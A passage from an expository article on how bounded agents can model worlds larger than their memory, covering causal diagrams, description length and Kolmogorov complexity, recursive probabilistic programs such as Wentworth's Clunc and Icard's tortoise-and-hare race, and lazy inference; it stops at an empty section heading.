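# Representing worlds larger than an agent's memory through compressible structure in probabilistic models

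## Why can an agent not simply store its world?

A world model is whatever an agent uses to assign probabilities to what it hasn't seen, given what it has seen and what it might do. Animals, people, robots and software agents all need one in some form, but the world always contains far more than they can hold in memory. A bounded agent, which has limited memory and computing time, therefore cannot store a full copy. It can sometimes store a much smaller model that gives the same predictions. If the same kinds of parts follow the same rules in many places, a short probabilistic program (a program that makes random choices and so defines a distribution over its possible runs) can contain each rule once and apply it everywhere.

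The idea combines causal diagrams, which statisticians and computer scientists use to break a large distribution into small pieces, with algorithmic information theory, which measures how short a description of something can be.

### The full table

A random variable is a quantity whose value may be uncertain, such as whether a patient has flu. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values for a set of variables. *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Koller and Friedman, 2009) uses a small medical example with five variables: the season, which has four values, and flu, hay fever, congestion and muscle pain, each either present or absent. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations, so the joint distribution is a table of 64 probabilities. The table needs only 63 numbers, because the probabilities sum to one and the last can be calculated from the others.

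Such a table can be used to answer any question about its variables, even one that nobody foresaw when filling it in. Suppose a patient arrives in the fall with congestion and no muscle pain. The probability of flu is the sum of the entries that match those facts and have flu present, divided by the sum of all the entries that match those facts.

The table quickly becomes too large to store. With *n* yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the table needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Ten variables need 1,023 and thirty need about a billion. Even a tiny world of three hundred variables, roughly the light switches in one office building, needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that all the matter in the universe could register about 10⁹⁰ bits, so that table would not fit even at one bit per probability. His estimate rises to about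 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too, though he notes that no complete quantum theory of gravity exists to confirm this. A table for four hundred variables would exceed even that.

### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram is a graph without cycles whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a rule at each variable for its value given its direct causes, known as its parents. The method goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. A causal diagram replaces the one large table with a product of small ones:

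$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i)$$

In the medical example, the season influences flu and hay fever, both illnesses influence congestion, and flu alone influences muscle pain. The season needs 3 numbers. Flu and hay fever need 4 each, one for each season. Congestion needs 4, one for each combination of the two illnesses, and muscle pain needs 2. The total is 17 numbers instead of 63, and multiplying five entries, one for each variable, recovers any of the original 64 probabilities.

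The diagram needs fewer numbers only because some arrows are missing. An agent that leaves out the arrow from season to congestion assumes that, once a doctor knows whether the patient has flu and whether she has hay fever, the season gives no further information about congestion. If that assumption is false, for example because dry indoor air in winter blocks noses without any illness, the diagram needs the arrow, the table for congestion grows from 4 numbers to 16, and the total rises to 29.

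The arrows in Koller and Friedman's framework need only represent statistical dependence. If they also represent causes, the agent can work out what would happen if it acted. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The agent computes the result by deleting every arrow pointing into *X*, fixing the value of *X*, and leaving every other rule unchanged. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the notation, called this step surgery, as *Causality, mediation and time* recounts.

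Three variables are enough to show the difference. Let *C* be whether a patient is severely ill, *X* whether she takes a drug, and *Y* whether she recovers, with arrows from *C* to *X*, from *C* to *Y* and from *X* to *Y*. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all patients are severely ill, and that doctors give the drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Severe patients recover 50% of the time with the drug and 30% without it, while mild patients recover 90% of the time with it and 70% without it. So the drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both groups.

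Someone who only observes will see the opposite. Most of the people who took the drug were severely ill, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%, while those who went without it recovered 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62% of the time. Intervening cuts the arrow from illness to treatment, so the severe and mild cases return to equal weight:

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_{c} P(c)\, P(Y \mid c, x)$$

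This gives 70% recovery if everyone takes the drug and 50% if nobody does.

This diagram saves no memory. Every pair of variables has an arrow between them, so it needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 numbers, as many as the full table. It does add the direction of the arrows, which the joint distribution does not determine. If we reverse the arrow between *C* and *X*, so that the drug affects how ill people are, the diagram still fits the same table, but forcing everyone to take the drug now yields 58%. An agent that acts therefore needs the diagram even when the table would fit in memory.

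An agent saves memory when most possible arrows between variables are absent. A yes-or-no variable with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, one for each combination of parent values. If no variable has more than three parents, each needs at most eight numbers, so 300 variables need at most 2,400. These fit in a few pages, while the full table would not fit in the universe. The agent must also record each variable's parents, which adds at most about 8,100 bits because identifying one variable among 300 takes nine bits.

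The limit on parents matters because a variable with twenty parents needs over a million numbers if its rule is a plain table. Some such cases allow more compact rules, such as the "noisy-OR" that Koller, Friedman and colleagues mention in *Graphical Models in a Nutshell*. In a noisy-OR, each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, so the number of values needed grows by one with each added cause instead of doubling.

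### A diagram still grows with the world

With sparse diagrams, the amount of numbers to store grows linearly with the number of variables instead of exponentially. If each variable has the same number of parents, doubling the variables about doubles the numbers needed. This is usually good enough for a hospital's diagnostic software, because it covers a chosen set of variables and can run on as large a computer as the hospital is willing to pay for.

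It is not good enough for an agent that models the world it lives in. The agent's memory consists of some of the world's parts, and the diagram needs at least one number for every part, including all the parts outside the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists holding an exact model of the environment among the things that only an agent larger than its environment can do straightforwardly. (Being part of the world also brings puzzles of self-reference, which are a separate matter from the shortage of space.)

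Adding memory does not remove the shortage. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize machine learning's "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is bigger than any agent in it. Their environment is a computation over an unbounded collection of cells, and the agent is a finite patch of those cells, so the environment has greater capacity however large the patch is. They conclude that such an agent should keep adapting for as long as it runs, since it may never have room for a fixed optimal solution.

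Their setting also offers a solution, because all the cells follow the same local rule. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which the next colour of each cell depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. In a causal diagram of one time step, each cell therefore has nine parents and a table of 2⁹ = 512 entries. Separate tables for a million cells would need 512 million entries, but the tables are identical, so an agent can store one table and a short program that applies it to every cell. This takes 512 bits plus the program, whatever the size of the grid. Recursive models, in which a finite program represents an infinite causal diagram, depend on the same saving.

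### How short can a description be?

The Game of Life compresses well because someone designed it with a single rule. Description length measures how far other worlds compress. It is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. If that language is a general-purpose programming language, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then halts.

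Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row. A one-line loop prints them, and only its counter, which takes about 14 bits here, must grow for longer strings. A short program can also print the first million digits of π, even though they look patternless.

Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes *K*(*x*) by at most the length of a translator, however long *x* is, because any such language can run a translator for any other. For a short string, the translator's length can outweigh everything else, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the complexity of a single string, stated on its own, means little. The measure is informative about long strings and about how complexity grows with length.

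A more serious limitation is that no program can compute *K*. If one could, a small routine could use it to go through the whole numbers in order, stop at the first whose complexity is at least a billion bits, and print it. That routine, including the figure "one billion", would take up perhaps a few thousand bits. It would therefore be a description of the number far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the number's complexity. Any compression program still gives an upper bound on *K*, since its output plus the decompressor is a description of the original.

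Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and simple counting proves it. The count is cleanest for self-delimiting programs, in which no program is the opening segment of another, so that the machine always knows where a program ends. Imagine feeding the machine random bits. A particular program of length *L* comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, and since no two programs can both match the start of the same sequence, these probabilities sum to at most one. It follows that at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs have length *n* − *c* or less. Each prints at most one string, while there are 2ⁿ strings of length *n*. The fraction of strings that shrink by *c* bits or more is therefore below 2⁻ᶜ, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, derive. For ten bits that is fewer than one string in 1,000. (Without the self-delimiting condition the same count gives one in 512.)

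Saving ten bits is trivial, and an agent with limited memory needs to save far more. Suppose the complete history of a world takes a million bits and the agent has room for half a million. The fraction of such histories that the agent could store exactly is below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A cleverer compression format cannot help, because the count covers every format that a computer can decode.

The counting argument gives no reason to think that our world is incompressible, because our world was not drawn at random from all possible bit strings. It does show that compact models exist only for worlds with regularities, so an agent that relies on a compact model is assuming that its world has them. Support for that assumption has to come from experience. Koller and Friedman report that in many of the distributions people want to model, variables tend to interact directly with very few others. Physical laws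 also hold in the same form across enormous numbers of cases. Neither observation guarantees that the regularities extend to everything an agent cares about.

### A short law and a long history

The counting argument seems to conflict with the promise of short probabilistic programs. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly produce a string with no description much shorter than a million bits. Yet a one-line program that makes a million tosses, each with probability one half of heads, describes the coin completely.

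The one-line program describes a law, which is a distribution over all possible records of tosses. It gives the odds of every toss without storing any results. The million bits describe a history, the one record that occurred.

Grünwald and Vitányi make the division precise by showing that, up to a constant, the shortest description of any string splits into two parts: a model for its regular aspects, and the remaining bits needed to pick out this string given the model. They illustrate the split with observations of heavenly bodies. The laws of gravity and the settings of the instruments make up the first part, and the measurement errors make up the second. When the model is a probability distribution *P*, the total comes to roughly

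$$\text{(bits for the law)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{history})}$$

Suppose a coin is biased and lands heads 90% of the time. Stating the bias makes the law a few bits longer than before, but the record of a million tosses now takes only about 469,000 bits, because most of the tosses are unsurprising. If the tosses instead alternate strictly between heads and tails, the record takes zero bits once the law includes that pattern.

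A short law is useful to the extent that it makes what actually happens probable, so a description's length should include both the law and the bits the law leaves unexplained. The law "every record is equally likely" is one line long and consistent with every world. But in the world of strictly alternating tosses, it leaves a million bits of history unexplained, while a law of similar length would leave none. A law that simply lists the record also leaves nothing unexplained, but it compresses nothing.

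The separation helps a bounded agent as long as the agent can ignore most of the history. Grünwald and Vitányi describe sending a picture of rain through a channel of limited capacity. The sender transmits only the fact that it is rain, and the receiver places the drops at random. This is enough for most purposes, which do not depend on where each drop fell. But a gambler who has bet on toss number 4,017 needs the outcome of that toss, and he cannot work it out from the coin's probability distribution.

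### Four costs

A usable model therefore needs more than a short program for the world. Koller and Friedman name representation, inference and learning as the critical components of an intelligent system. An agent that keeps observing must also carry forward what it has found out, so the approach can be judged by the resources it needs for each of these four tasks.

Compression most directly reduces the memory needed to store the model, which is measured by the description length of the program. The agent must also store its belief state, which is its distribution over the present state of the world given all it has observed, and this can take far more memory. For example, if an agent has looked at 500,000 of a million fair coins and may need any of the results later, its model fits in one line, but it must remember 500,000 bits.

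An agent needs time to answer questions, as well as memory for the intermediate steps. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program may be very short and still take longer to answer than the agent has. Finzi and colleagues point to pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a small secret seed into a long string. Cryptographers conjecture that some of these generators produce strings that an observer without the seed cannot distinguish from coin tosses in any realistic amount of computing time. A world built that way would look random to such an observer, even if its program were short.

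The agent still has to learn the model by finding the program from limited experience. Because *K* is uncomputable, no general procedure can determine whether the best program found so far is the shortest possible.

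## How can a finite program stand for an infinite causal diagram?

Every cell in the Game of Life follows the same rule, so the rule only has to be stored once. Recursion, in which a function calls itself, extends this saving to worlds that do not form a grid. The programmer writes a rule once, and each call applies it to a new set of variables. If the calls can go on without limit, a program of a few lines defines a causal diagram with infinitely many variables.

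### The factorial diagram

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, explains the idea with the factorial function. The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and this program computes it:

```
f(n):
    if n == 0: return 1
    otherwise: return n * f(n-1)
```

To find f(5) the computer needs f(4), for which it needs f(3), and so on down to f(0), which is 1.

A causal diagram of this calculation has a variable for every intermediate value. Each call contributes five: the input *n*, the test of whether *n* is zero, the answer returned by the next call, the product of *n* and that answer, and the output. The output is 1 if *n* is zero and the product otherwise. The call for 5 passes 4 to the next call, which returns its output. Every call has the same variables and arrows, so the whole diagram is a stack of copies of one small diagram. Writing out all the copies is called unrolling.

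The stack is infinite because the copy for *n* = 0 also contains a product, which requires f(−1), which requires f(−2), and so on. f(5) still has a definite value, because at *n* = 0 the output is 1 whatever the product might be. A computer that uses lazy evaluation, computing values only when they are needed, never goes below zero to find f(5). Computing f(−1) never finishes, because each call moves further from zero.

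We can also use the diagram to answer what-if questions. Wentworth asks what f(5) would be if f(3) were 11. The question is clear as an intervention, though it makes little sense as arithmetic because f(3) can only be 6. We set the output of the copy for *n* = 3 to 11 and leave every other rule alone. Then f(4) is 4 × 11 = 44 and f(5) is 5 × 44 = 220, instead of 120.

This intervention changes one variable in one copy, whereas editing the program text would change every copy. For example, if we rewrite the program so that it always uses 11 as the result of the next call, f(5) becomes 5 × 11 = 55. So a model that reuses its parts needs a way to specify which copy an intervention applies to. When Wentworth described a software library for such diagrams in *Trace*, he was still deciding whether its notation should favour changes to the program or changes to a particular run.

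### Models that call modified copies of themselves

*Trace* explains that people usually store a causal diagram by giving every variable its own name and listing its parents. An infinite diagram would need an infinite list. Wentworth instead lets names repeat across copies, each with its own *n* and its own output. The computer finds a variable by first locating the copy and then looking up the rule for that name inside it.

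He then treats a function call as an intervention. To call f(4) from inside f(5), the computer takes a copy of the model and applies do(*n* = 4) to it. Wentworth sets this out in an invented notation called Clunc, in which a model is a list of variables with a rule for each:

```
quad = { x = 4
         constant = 3
         linear = 2*x + constant
         result = x*x + linear }
```

Here linear is 11 and result is 27. The expression do(quad, x=2) makes a copy in which linear is 7 and result is 11. An ordinary function lets its caller choose only the inputs, but do() can override any variable. For example, do(quad, linear=0) leaves x at 4 and makes result 16. One line in the factorial model, do(factorial, n=n-1), calls the model itself and produces the infinite stack.

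Rules in Clunc can also draw random values, and each new copy makes its own draws. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per line, as in any causal diagram. When a line calls a submodel (a piece written once and used in many places), that line's factor comes from the modified copy of the submodel.

Wentworth works through an electronic circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. Its basic part is a NAND gate, whose output is low only when both inputs are high. Real gates are noisy, so the submodel for a gate gives a distribution over output voltages. If a line sets a voltage *V* by calling the gate on voltages *a* and *b*, its factor is

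$$P(V = v \mid a, b) = P_{\text{NAND}}(\text{result} = v \mid do(\text{inputs} = a, b))$$

Four NAND gates make an XOR gate, which tests whether its two inputs differ. Two XOR gates and three more NAND gates make a unit that adds one column of digits, and 32 of these units in a row make a 32-bit adder. The unrolled model contains 32 × 11 = 352 noisy gates, but an engineer describes a gate's noise only once. If she later measures the noise more accurately, she changes one submodel and all 352 copies change with it.

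Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell conclude that reuse lets a model represent a world bigger than the agent's memory if the world has a lot of compressible structure. Their example is the factorial program, whose diagram is infinite.

The factorial program is an easy case because its copies differ only in ways that the program can calculate. Most real objects of the same kind also differ in ways that no rule predicts. Wentworth suggests modelling a car with a flat tyre as the general car model with one variable overridden. This works, but each override takes memory. Suppose the general model takes a million bits and the peculiarities of each car take a thousand. A thousand cars then need two million bits, instead of about a billion for a separate full model of each. The total still grows with the number of cars whose peculiarities the agent wants to remember.

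So the claim holds for a world's rules, but it holds for the world's details only to the extent that the rules predict them or the agent can ignore them. Wentworth and Lorell also say that nobody yet knows exactly how an agent should update a large model of this kind after observing something.

### Earlier template models

Researchers were reusing parts of diagrams long before Clunc. Statisticians draw a box called a plate around the part of a diagram that repeats and write the number of copies in its corner. A dynamic Bayesian network, which Dean and Kanazawa described in 1989, repeats a diagram through time. The variables at each moment depend on those at the moment before, and the same rules apply at every step, as they do in the Game of Life.

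Plates and dynamic Bayesian networks repeat their contents in a fixed arrangement. In 2000, Avi Pfeffer and Daphne Koller published a language for recursive probability models, in which a submodel can refer to further copies of itself. Such models suit family trees, because a person's genes depend on those of two parents, whose genes depend on those of their own parents. In 2008, Noah Goodman and colleagues introduced Church, a language that goes further and lets any program with random choices define a distribution.

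Programs can also describe variables without a fixed list of parents. A rule might search back through weather records until it finds the most recent rainy day, so there is no fixed limit on how many earlier days it reads. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) allows such rules and contrasts its models with dynamic Bayesian networks, where each variable depends on only finitely many others.

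### The tortoise and the hare

The factorial program makes no random choices. The philosopher Thomas Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, gives a short program that does. A tortoise starts at position 1 and a hare at position 0. At each step the tortoise moves forward by one. The hare stays where it is with probability 3/4, and otherwise jumps forward by a whole number from 1 to 7, each equally likely:

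```
T[0] = 1;  H[0] = 0
while H[t] < T[t]:
    T[t+1] = T[t] + 1
    H[t+1] = H[t]
    with probability 1/4:  H[t+1] = H[t] + random(1 to 7)
```

Icard draws the causal diagram as two infinite chains. In one, each position of the tortoise determines its next position, and in the other, each position of the hare influences its next position.

He gives the probability that the hare has caught up by time 2 as about 0.36, and we can derive this by hand. At time 1 the tortoise is at 2. The hare has jumped with probability 1/4, and six of the seven possible jumps take it to 2 or beyond, so it has already caught up with probability 6/28. Otherwise it is still at 0, with probability 21/28, or at 1, with probability 1/28. At time 2 the tortoise is at 3. A hare at 0 catches it with a jump of three or more, which has probability 5/28. A hare at 1 needs a jump of two or more, which has probability 6/28.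 In total,

$$\frac{6}{28} + \frac{21}{28}\cdot\frac{5}{28} + \frac{1}{28}\cdot\frac{6}{28} = \frac{279}{784} \approx 0.36$$

The first term counts the runs in which the hare had already caught up at time 1, when the program stops. If the race continued, the tortoise could sometimes retake the lead, and the probability that the hare is level or ahead at time 2 would be about 0.33.

Now suppose we intervene and put the hare at position 1 at time 1. The tortoise is at 2, so the race goes on, and the hare catches up at time 2 only if it jumps two or more. The probability falls from 0.36 to 6/28, or about 0.21, even though position 1 is better for the hare than position 0, where it usually is at that time. It falls because the intervention rules out the long early jump, which accounts for more than half of the original probability.

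In this model, merely observing the hare at position 1 also gives 0.21, because nothing in the race influences both the hare's position at time 1 and its later jumps. In the earlier drug example, by contrast, the severity of the illness influenced both who took the drug and who recovered.

We can also use the program to work out what would have happened in a particular race if something had been different. Suppose we saw the hare move to 1 at time 1, stay there at time 2, and jump three places at time 3, which put it at 4, level with the tortoise. To find out whether it would still have caught up by time 3 if it had not moved at time 1, Icard follows a method of Judea Pearl's. We first infer which random choices produced the race we saw, then intervene to put the hare at 0 at time 1, and rerun the program with the same choices. The hare again stays put at time 2 and jumps three places at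 time 3, but this takes it only to 3, so it does not catch up.

The same intervention would give the hare about a 30% chance of catching up by time 3 if we had not seen the race, but because we saw it, we know the chance is zero. By time 4 the hare would have made another random jump, which nobody observed, and its chance of catching up by then is 3/14.

### Runs that never end

Icard's race ends with probability 1. The hare jumps a quarter of the time and moves four places per jump on average, so its average speed is one place per step, the same as the tortoise's. The tortoise's lead therefore varies randomly, with no tendency to grow or shrink. In *Beyond Almost-Sure Termination*, Icard (2017) uses a version with a longer head start and points out that this kind of random walk eventually reaches zero.

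If the tortoise moves even slightly faster than the hare, its lead grows on average, and in some runs the hare never catches up. A standard approximation for random walks puts the probability of this at roughly 3% when the tortoise starts five places ahead and moves 1% faster.

The two programs are hard to tell apart by running them. Icard simulated the race with equal average speeds and stopped any run that reached ten million steps. About three quarters of the runs ended within 100 steps, but the average length was in the tens of thousands of steps. Without the cut-off, the average would be infinite. If it were finite, a theorem about fair games would require the average lead at the end to equal the lead at the start, but the race ends only when the lead is zero or below. So even the race that is certain to end can take longer than any computer could run. Icard concludes that a run that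 never ends is in practice no worse than one that ends after an enormous time.

He also argues that excluding programs that might run forever would be hard. One can confirm that an ordinary program halts by running it until it does, but running a random program can't confirm that it halts with probability 1, because some runs may still be going after any number of steps. Researchers can prove that particular programs, such as the race, halt with probability 1, but no general procedure can decide this for every program. An agent that builds models from loops and simple arithmetic would therefore have to restrict itself severely to be sure of avoiding programs that might run forever.

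Such programs still define probabilities for their possible final results, but these add up to less than one. The shortfall is the probability that the program never finishes. An agent can approximate the probability of any final result from below by running the program for longer and adding up the probabilities of the runs that have ended with that result. It can also ask about events early in a run. The hare's position at time 10, for instance, depends on at most ten steps, however long the race lasts.

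### Which diagrams can a program define?

Icard draws an arrow from *X* to *Y*, meaning that *X* is a direct cause of *Y*, if changing *X* can change *Y* while every other variable is held fixed. In a program with random choices, changing *X* only needs to change the probabilities of *Y*'s values. This definition does not depend on how the program is written.

On a strict reading of this definition, the two chains leave out some arrows in the race. If we move the hare ahead of the tortoise at time 2, the program stops and the tortoise never receives a position for time 3, so the hare influences the tortoise through the stopping rule. The two chains are accurate while the race is running.

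There is also no general method for deciding which arrows belong in a program's causal diagram. Icard proves that direct causation is only semi-decidable. If *X* is a direct cause of *Y*, a computer that tries pairs of interventions one by one will eventually find a pair that proves it, but otherwise the search may never end. For example, suppose a program runs a calculation on *X* and stores the result in *Y*. *X* is a direct cause of *Y* unless the calculation gives the same result for every input, and no algorithm can decide that for every possible calculation. An agent can therefore store a model without being able to work out all of its causal structure.

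Icard's other main result is a proof that every computably enumerable graph is the causal graph of some program. A graph is computably enumerable if some program could list all its arrows one by one, perhaps for ever. Almost all graphs over infinitely many variables still have no program that defines them, because finite programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while there are too many infinite graphs to number this way.

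Some of the graphs in Icard's theorem also contain cycles, so they are not causal diagrams in the usual sense. His example has two neighbours, Bea and Cam, each of whom would help Alf if he were in trouble and the other were not already helping. The program lets Bea check whether Cam is helping, then Cam check whether Bea is helping, and only then sends out whoever has decided to go. If Alf is in trouble, neither sees the other helping, so both go. But if we intervene so that Alf is in trouble and Bea is helping from the start, Cam sees her and stays home.

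This could not happen in a causal diagram without cycles. If Bea would have helped anyway, fixing her behaviour at "helping" should change nothing else. The program behaves differently because it reads Bea's variable before setting it, and an intervention holds that variable fixed from the beginning.

Ibeling and Icard identify the programs that avoid this problem. Each variable receives its value once and keeps it, and a computable schedule assigns every variable a whole-number time so that causes always come before their effects. The program must also eventually give every variable a value under every computable intervention, and fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway must change nothing. They prove that any such program gives the same values, under every computable intervention, as an infinite system of equations in which each variable depends only on earlier ones and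 a single program can evaluate every equation. Conversely, any such system has a program of this kind that matches it in the same way.

One half of the proof uses the same recursion as the factorial program. To turn equations into a program, Ibeling and Icard write a loop that visits every variable. When an equation depends on an earlier variable that has no value yet, the program calls itself to calculate that variable first. The loop must never halt, because there are infinitely many variables. The race fits these conditions if both animals keep running after the hare catches up and each time step has its own variable recording whether the hare has caught up by then.

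No schedule of whole-number times can cover the factorial diagram as Wentworth draws it. Each output depends on the output of the copy below, and the copies go down for ever, so the chain of causes has no beginning. We can solve this by laying out the same function in the other direction, starting with f(0) = 1, then calculating f(1) from it, then f(2), and so on. This gives the same values as the original program for every whole number from zero up.

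Ibeling and Icard find that some causal questions get no harder when the number of variables is unlimited. Checking a finite list of claims about interventions for consistency is NP-complete, as it is for finite diagrams. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one in every case. However, deciding whether one variable influences another in a particular program may be impossible.

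### Are repeated parts narrower than short programs?

Wentworth would like an agent to prefer diagrams with short descriptions, where the only way to shorten a description is to reuse sub-diagrams. He regards this as narrower than allowing any short program. He compares the digits 123123123…, which contain copies of themselves, with 123456789101112…, which never start to repeat even though a short program can print them. He argues that unrolling a recursive program produces only diagrams that repeat like the first sequence.

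Some readers disagreed, because repeated parts can carry out any computation. One of them cited Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Its causal diagram is one small piece repeated everywhere, but with a suitable starting row it can run any program, including one that prints 123456789101112…. A description that uses only repeated parts would then be longer than the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

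The readers are right about what repeated parts can compute, but Wentworth is right about diagrams whose variables we have already chosen. Suppose a world consists of variables *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃ and so on, and *X*₁ influences only those whose numbers are prime. A short program can list the arrows, but they never settle into a repeating pattern. We can restore the repetition by adding variables that test each number for primality, but this gives a different diagram. Icard's theorem covers the original diagram because his programs search in working memory, which does not count among the variables.

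For an agent that only predicts the *X* variables, the difference amounts to a few extra bits. It matters more if the agent can inspect the system and intervene on its parts. The larger diagram implies that something in the world carries out the primality tests and that interfering with it would change which variables *X*₁ influences. If the agent looks inside and finds no such mechanism, the larger diagram is wrong as a causal model, even though all its predictions about the *X* variables were correct.

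### An objection from quantum physics

Wentworth also says that our universe appears to be one giant causal diagram with repeated parts. A critic objected that quantum physics rules this out at microscopic precision, citing experiments that violate Bell's inequality, which limits how strongly distant events can be correlated if their only connection is a common cause.

In a game that illustrates the limit, two players in distant laboratories each receive a random bit and must answer with a bit, without communicating. They win if their answers match, except when both receive a 1, in which case their answers must differ. Whatever plan they agree on beforehand, they win at most 75% of the time on average. If they share entangled particles and base their answers on measurements of them, quantum mechanics predicts that they can win about 85% of the time. Experiments have confirmed correlations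 above the limit.

A causal diagram in which the players share a common cause and no arrows run between the laboratories cannot produce a winning rate above 75%. An arrow from one laboratory to the other would allow any winning rate, so the critic's conclusion that no causal diagram can describe the system is slightly too strong. But the influence would have to travel faster than light, and we would have to give up the idea that things directly affect only their surroundings.

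Wentworth replied that the diagram should contain the wavefunction, which physicists use to calculate the probabilities of all measurement results. An equation determines how the wavefunction of the whole system changes over time, so its state at each moment causes its state at the next. The critic answered that this diagram is only a single chain, so we learn little from it and it no longer describes a world made of parts. Wentworth agreed that the wavefunction does not divide neatly by location, but said it has plenty of internal structure, and that relating this structure to everyday objects is part of the problem he wants to solve.

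Wentworth's reply defends causality, but an agent that tracks the exact quantum state still loses the memory savings that causal diagrams were supposed to provide. The equation may be short, but the wavefunction of *n* particles with two states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers to write down. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, as many as in the full table for 300 light switches and far too many to store. An agent that models cars or weather does not need that precision, and the critic accepted that approximate causal diagrams are useful in practice.

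## How can an agent answer a question without unrolling the whole diagram?

A finite program that describes an infinite causal diagram is useful only if an agent can answer questions without writing out the whole diagram. Most questions depend on a small part of the diagram, so the agent can build that part and leave the rest as program text. This saves less work when the effects of an observation or a choice spread further through the diagram.

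### Computing only what a question needs

A computer that uses lazy evaluation finds f(4) with the factorial program by working down from the copy for *n* = 4 to the copy for *n* = 0, where the output is 1 and the computer can skip the product. It then completes the pending multiplications, ending with 4 × 6 = 24.

The computer has built five copies of the submodel. Four have all five variables, and the last has only its input, test and output, so the calculation uses 23 variables out of infinitely many. An intervention can reduce the work further. If we set f(3) to 11, the computer needs only that value and the copy for 4.

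In a program with random choices, chance determines how many steps the computer has to run. *Lazy Factored Inference for Functional Probabilistic Programming* (Pfeffer, Ruttenberg and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program that builds a list one letter at a time. Each step has a 50% chance of ending the list, a 30% chance of adding an *a* and a 20% chance of adding a *b*. We want the probability that the list contains a *b*. The list has no maximum length, so going through every possible list would take forever.

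Their algorithm expands the program to a limited depth and gives everything beyond it the value "unknown". After *n* steps, it is still unknown whether the list contains a *b* only if every step added an *a*, which has probability 0.3ⁿ. After five steps that is 0.0024, and the probability of a *b* must lie between 0.285 and 0.288. For a program this simple, we can also use the recursion to get the exact answer. The rest of the list after an *a* is generated in the same way as the whole list, so the probability *p* of a *b* satisfies *p* = 0.2 + 0.3*p*, which gives 2/7, or about 0.286. If we learn that the list contains an *a*, the probability of a *b* rises to 3/7, mainly because the list can no longer be empty.

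Pfeffer and colleagues also tried a harder problem, in which a hidden state moves up and down among 15 positions until it reaches one end. Given ten noisy observations, the algorithm had to find the probability that the state reaches the top first. At depth 40, it took less than a second to compute upper and lower bounds that were 0.0072 apart. A standard sampling method still had an error of 0.047 after about an hour.

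Expanding further never loosens the bounds unless it brings in new observations, but it doesn't always tighten them. In one of their programs, each variable copies the next one forever, so the bounds on any variable's probability of being true stay at 0 and 1 at every depth.

### Which variables matter?

An agent can use the arrows to rule out many variables before it calculates any probabilities. In the medical diagram, the season influences flu and hay fever, both illnesses influence congestion, and flu influences muscle pain. Suppose a doctor knows only that a patient has muscle pain and wants the probability of flu. She needs those two variables and their ancestors, the variables that influence them directly or through others. Here, that adds only the season. She can ignore hay fever and congestion because she has observed neither of them nor anything they influence.

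She can then use a test called d-separation to check whether each observation still matters. Information passes along a chain of causes, or between two effects of a common cause, unless she has observed the variable in the middle. But information passes between two causes of a common effect only if she has observed that effect or a variable downstream of it.

For example, if the doctor knows the season, muscle pain gives her no further information about hay fever. If she then learns that the patient is congested, muscle pain becomes evidence against hay fever, because it makes flu more likely and flu would account for the congestion.

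*Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) gives an algorithm that applies these rules by bouncing an imaginary ball along the arrows. It finds the tables and observations that a question might need, in time at most proportional to the size of the diagram. However, the ball also travels from causes to their effects to find observations, so it might never stop in an infinite diagram. An agent with an infinite diagram does better to start from the question and the observations and work back to their ancestors.

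A node can have infinitely many ancestors too. The ancestors of f(4) include f(−1), f(−2) and so on, because the arrows continue past zero. Lazy evaluation stops at zero because it uses the result of the test as well as the arrows.

### Random values that stay fixed

Suppose a program samples whether it rained on day 2 only when a question requires it. Any later question about day 2 must use the same weather. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) ensures this with stochastic memoization. The first time a program calls a memoized function with a particular input, it draws a random value and stores it. Later calls with that input return the stored value.

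Memoization changes the meaning of a program that makes random choices, while in an ordinary program it only saves time. Two calls to a function that flips a fair coin return the same result half the time, but if the function is memoized, they always do.

In the formal definition, a memoized function has a value for every input from the start, even if there are infinitely many inputs. Goodman and colleagues point out that the computer can draw each value when it first needs it and add it to a growing list. A model of the weather on every future day therefore only has to store its program and one entry for each day someone has asked about.

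Some calls should not share a value. A program that generates sentences may use its rule for nouns several times, and with memoization it would produce the same noun each time. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) notes that probabilistic grammars need a new random draw at every use. So whoever writes the model must decide which calls refer to the same thing in the world.

### Working memory and recomputation

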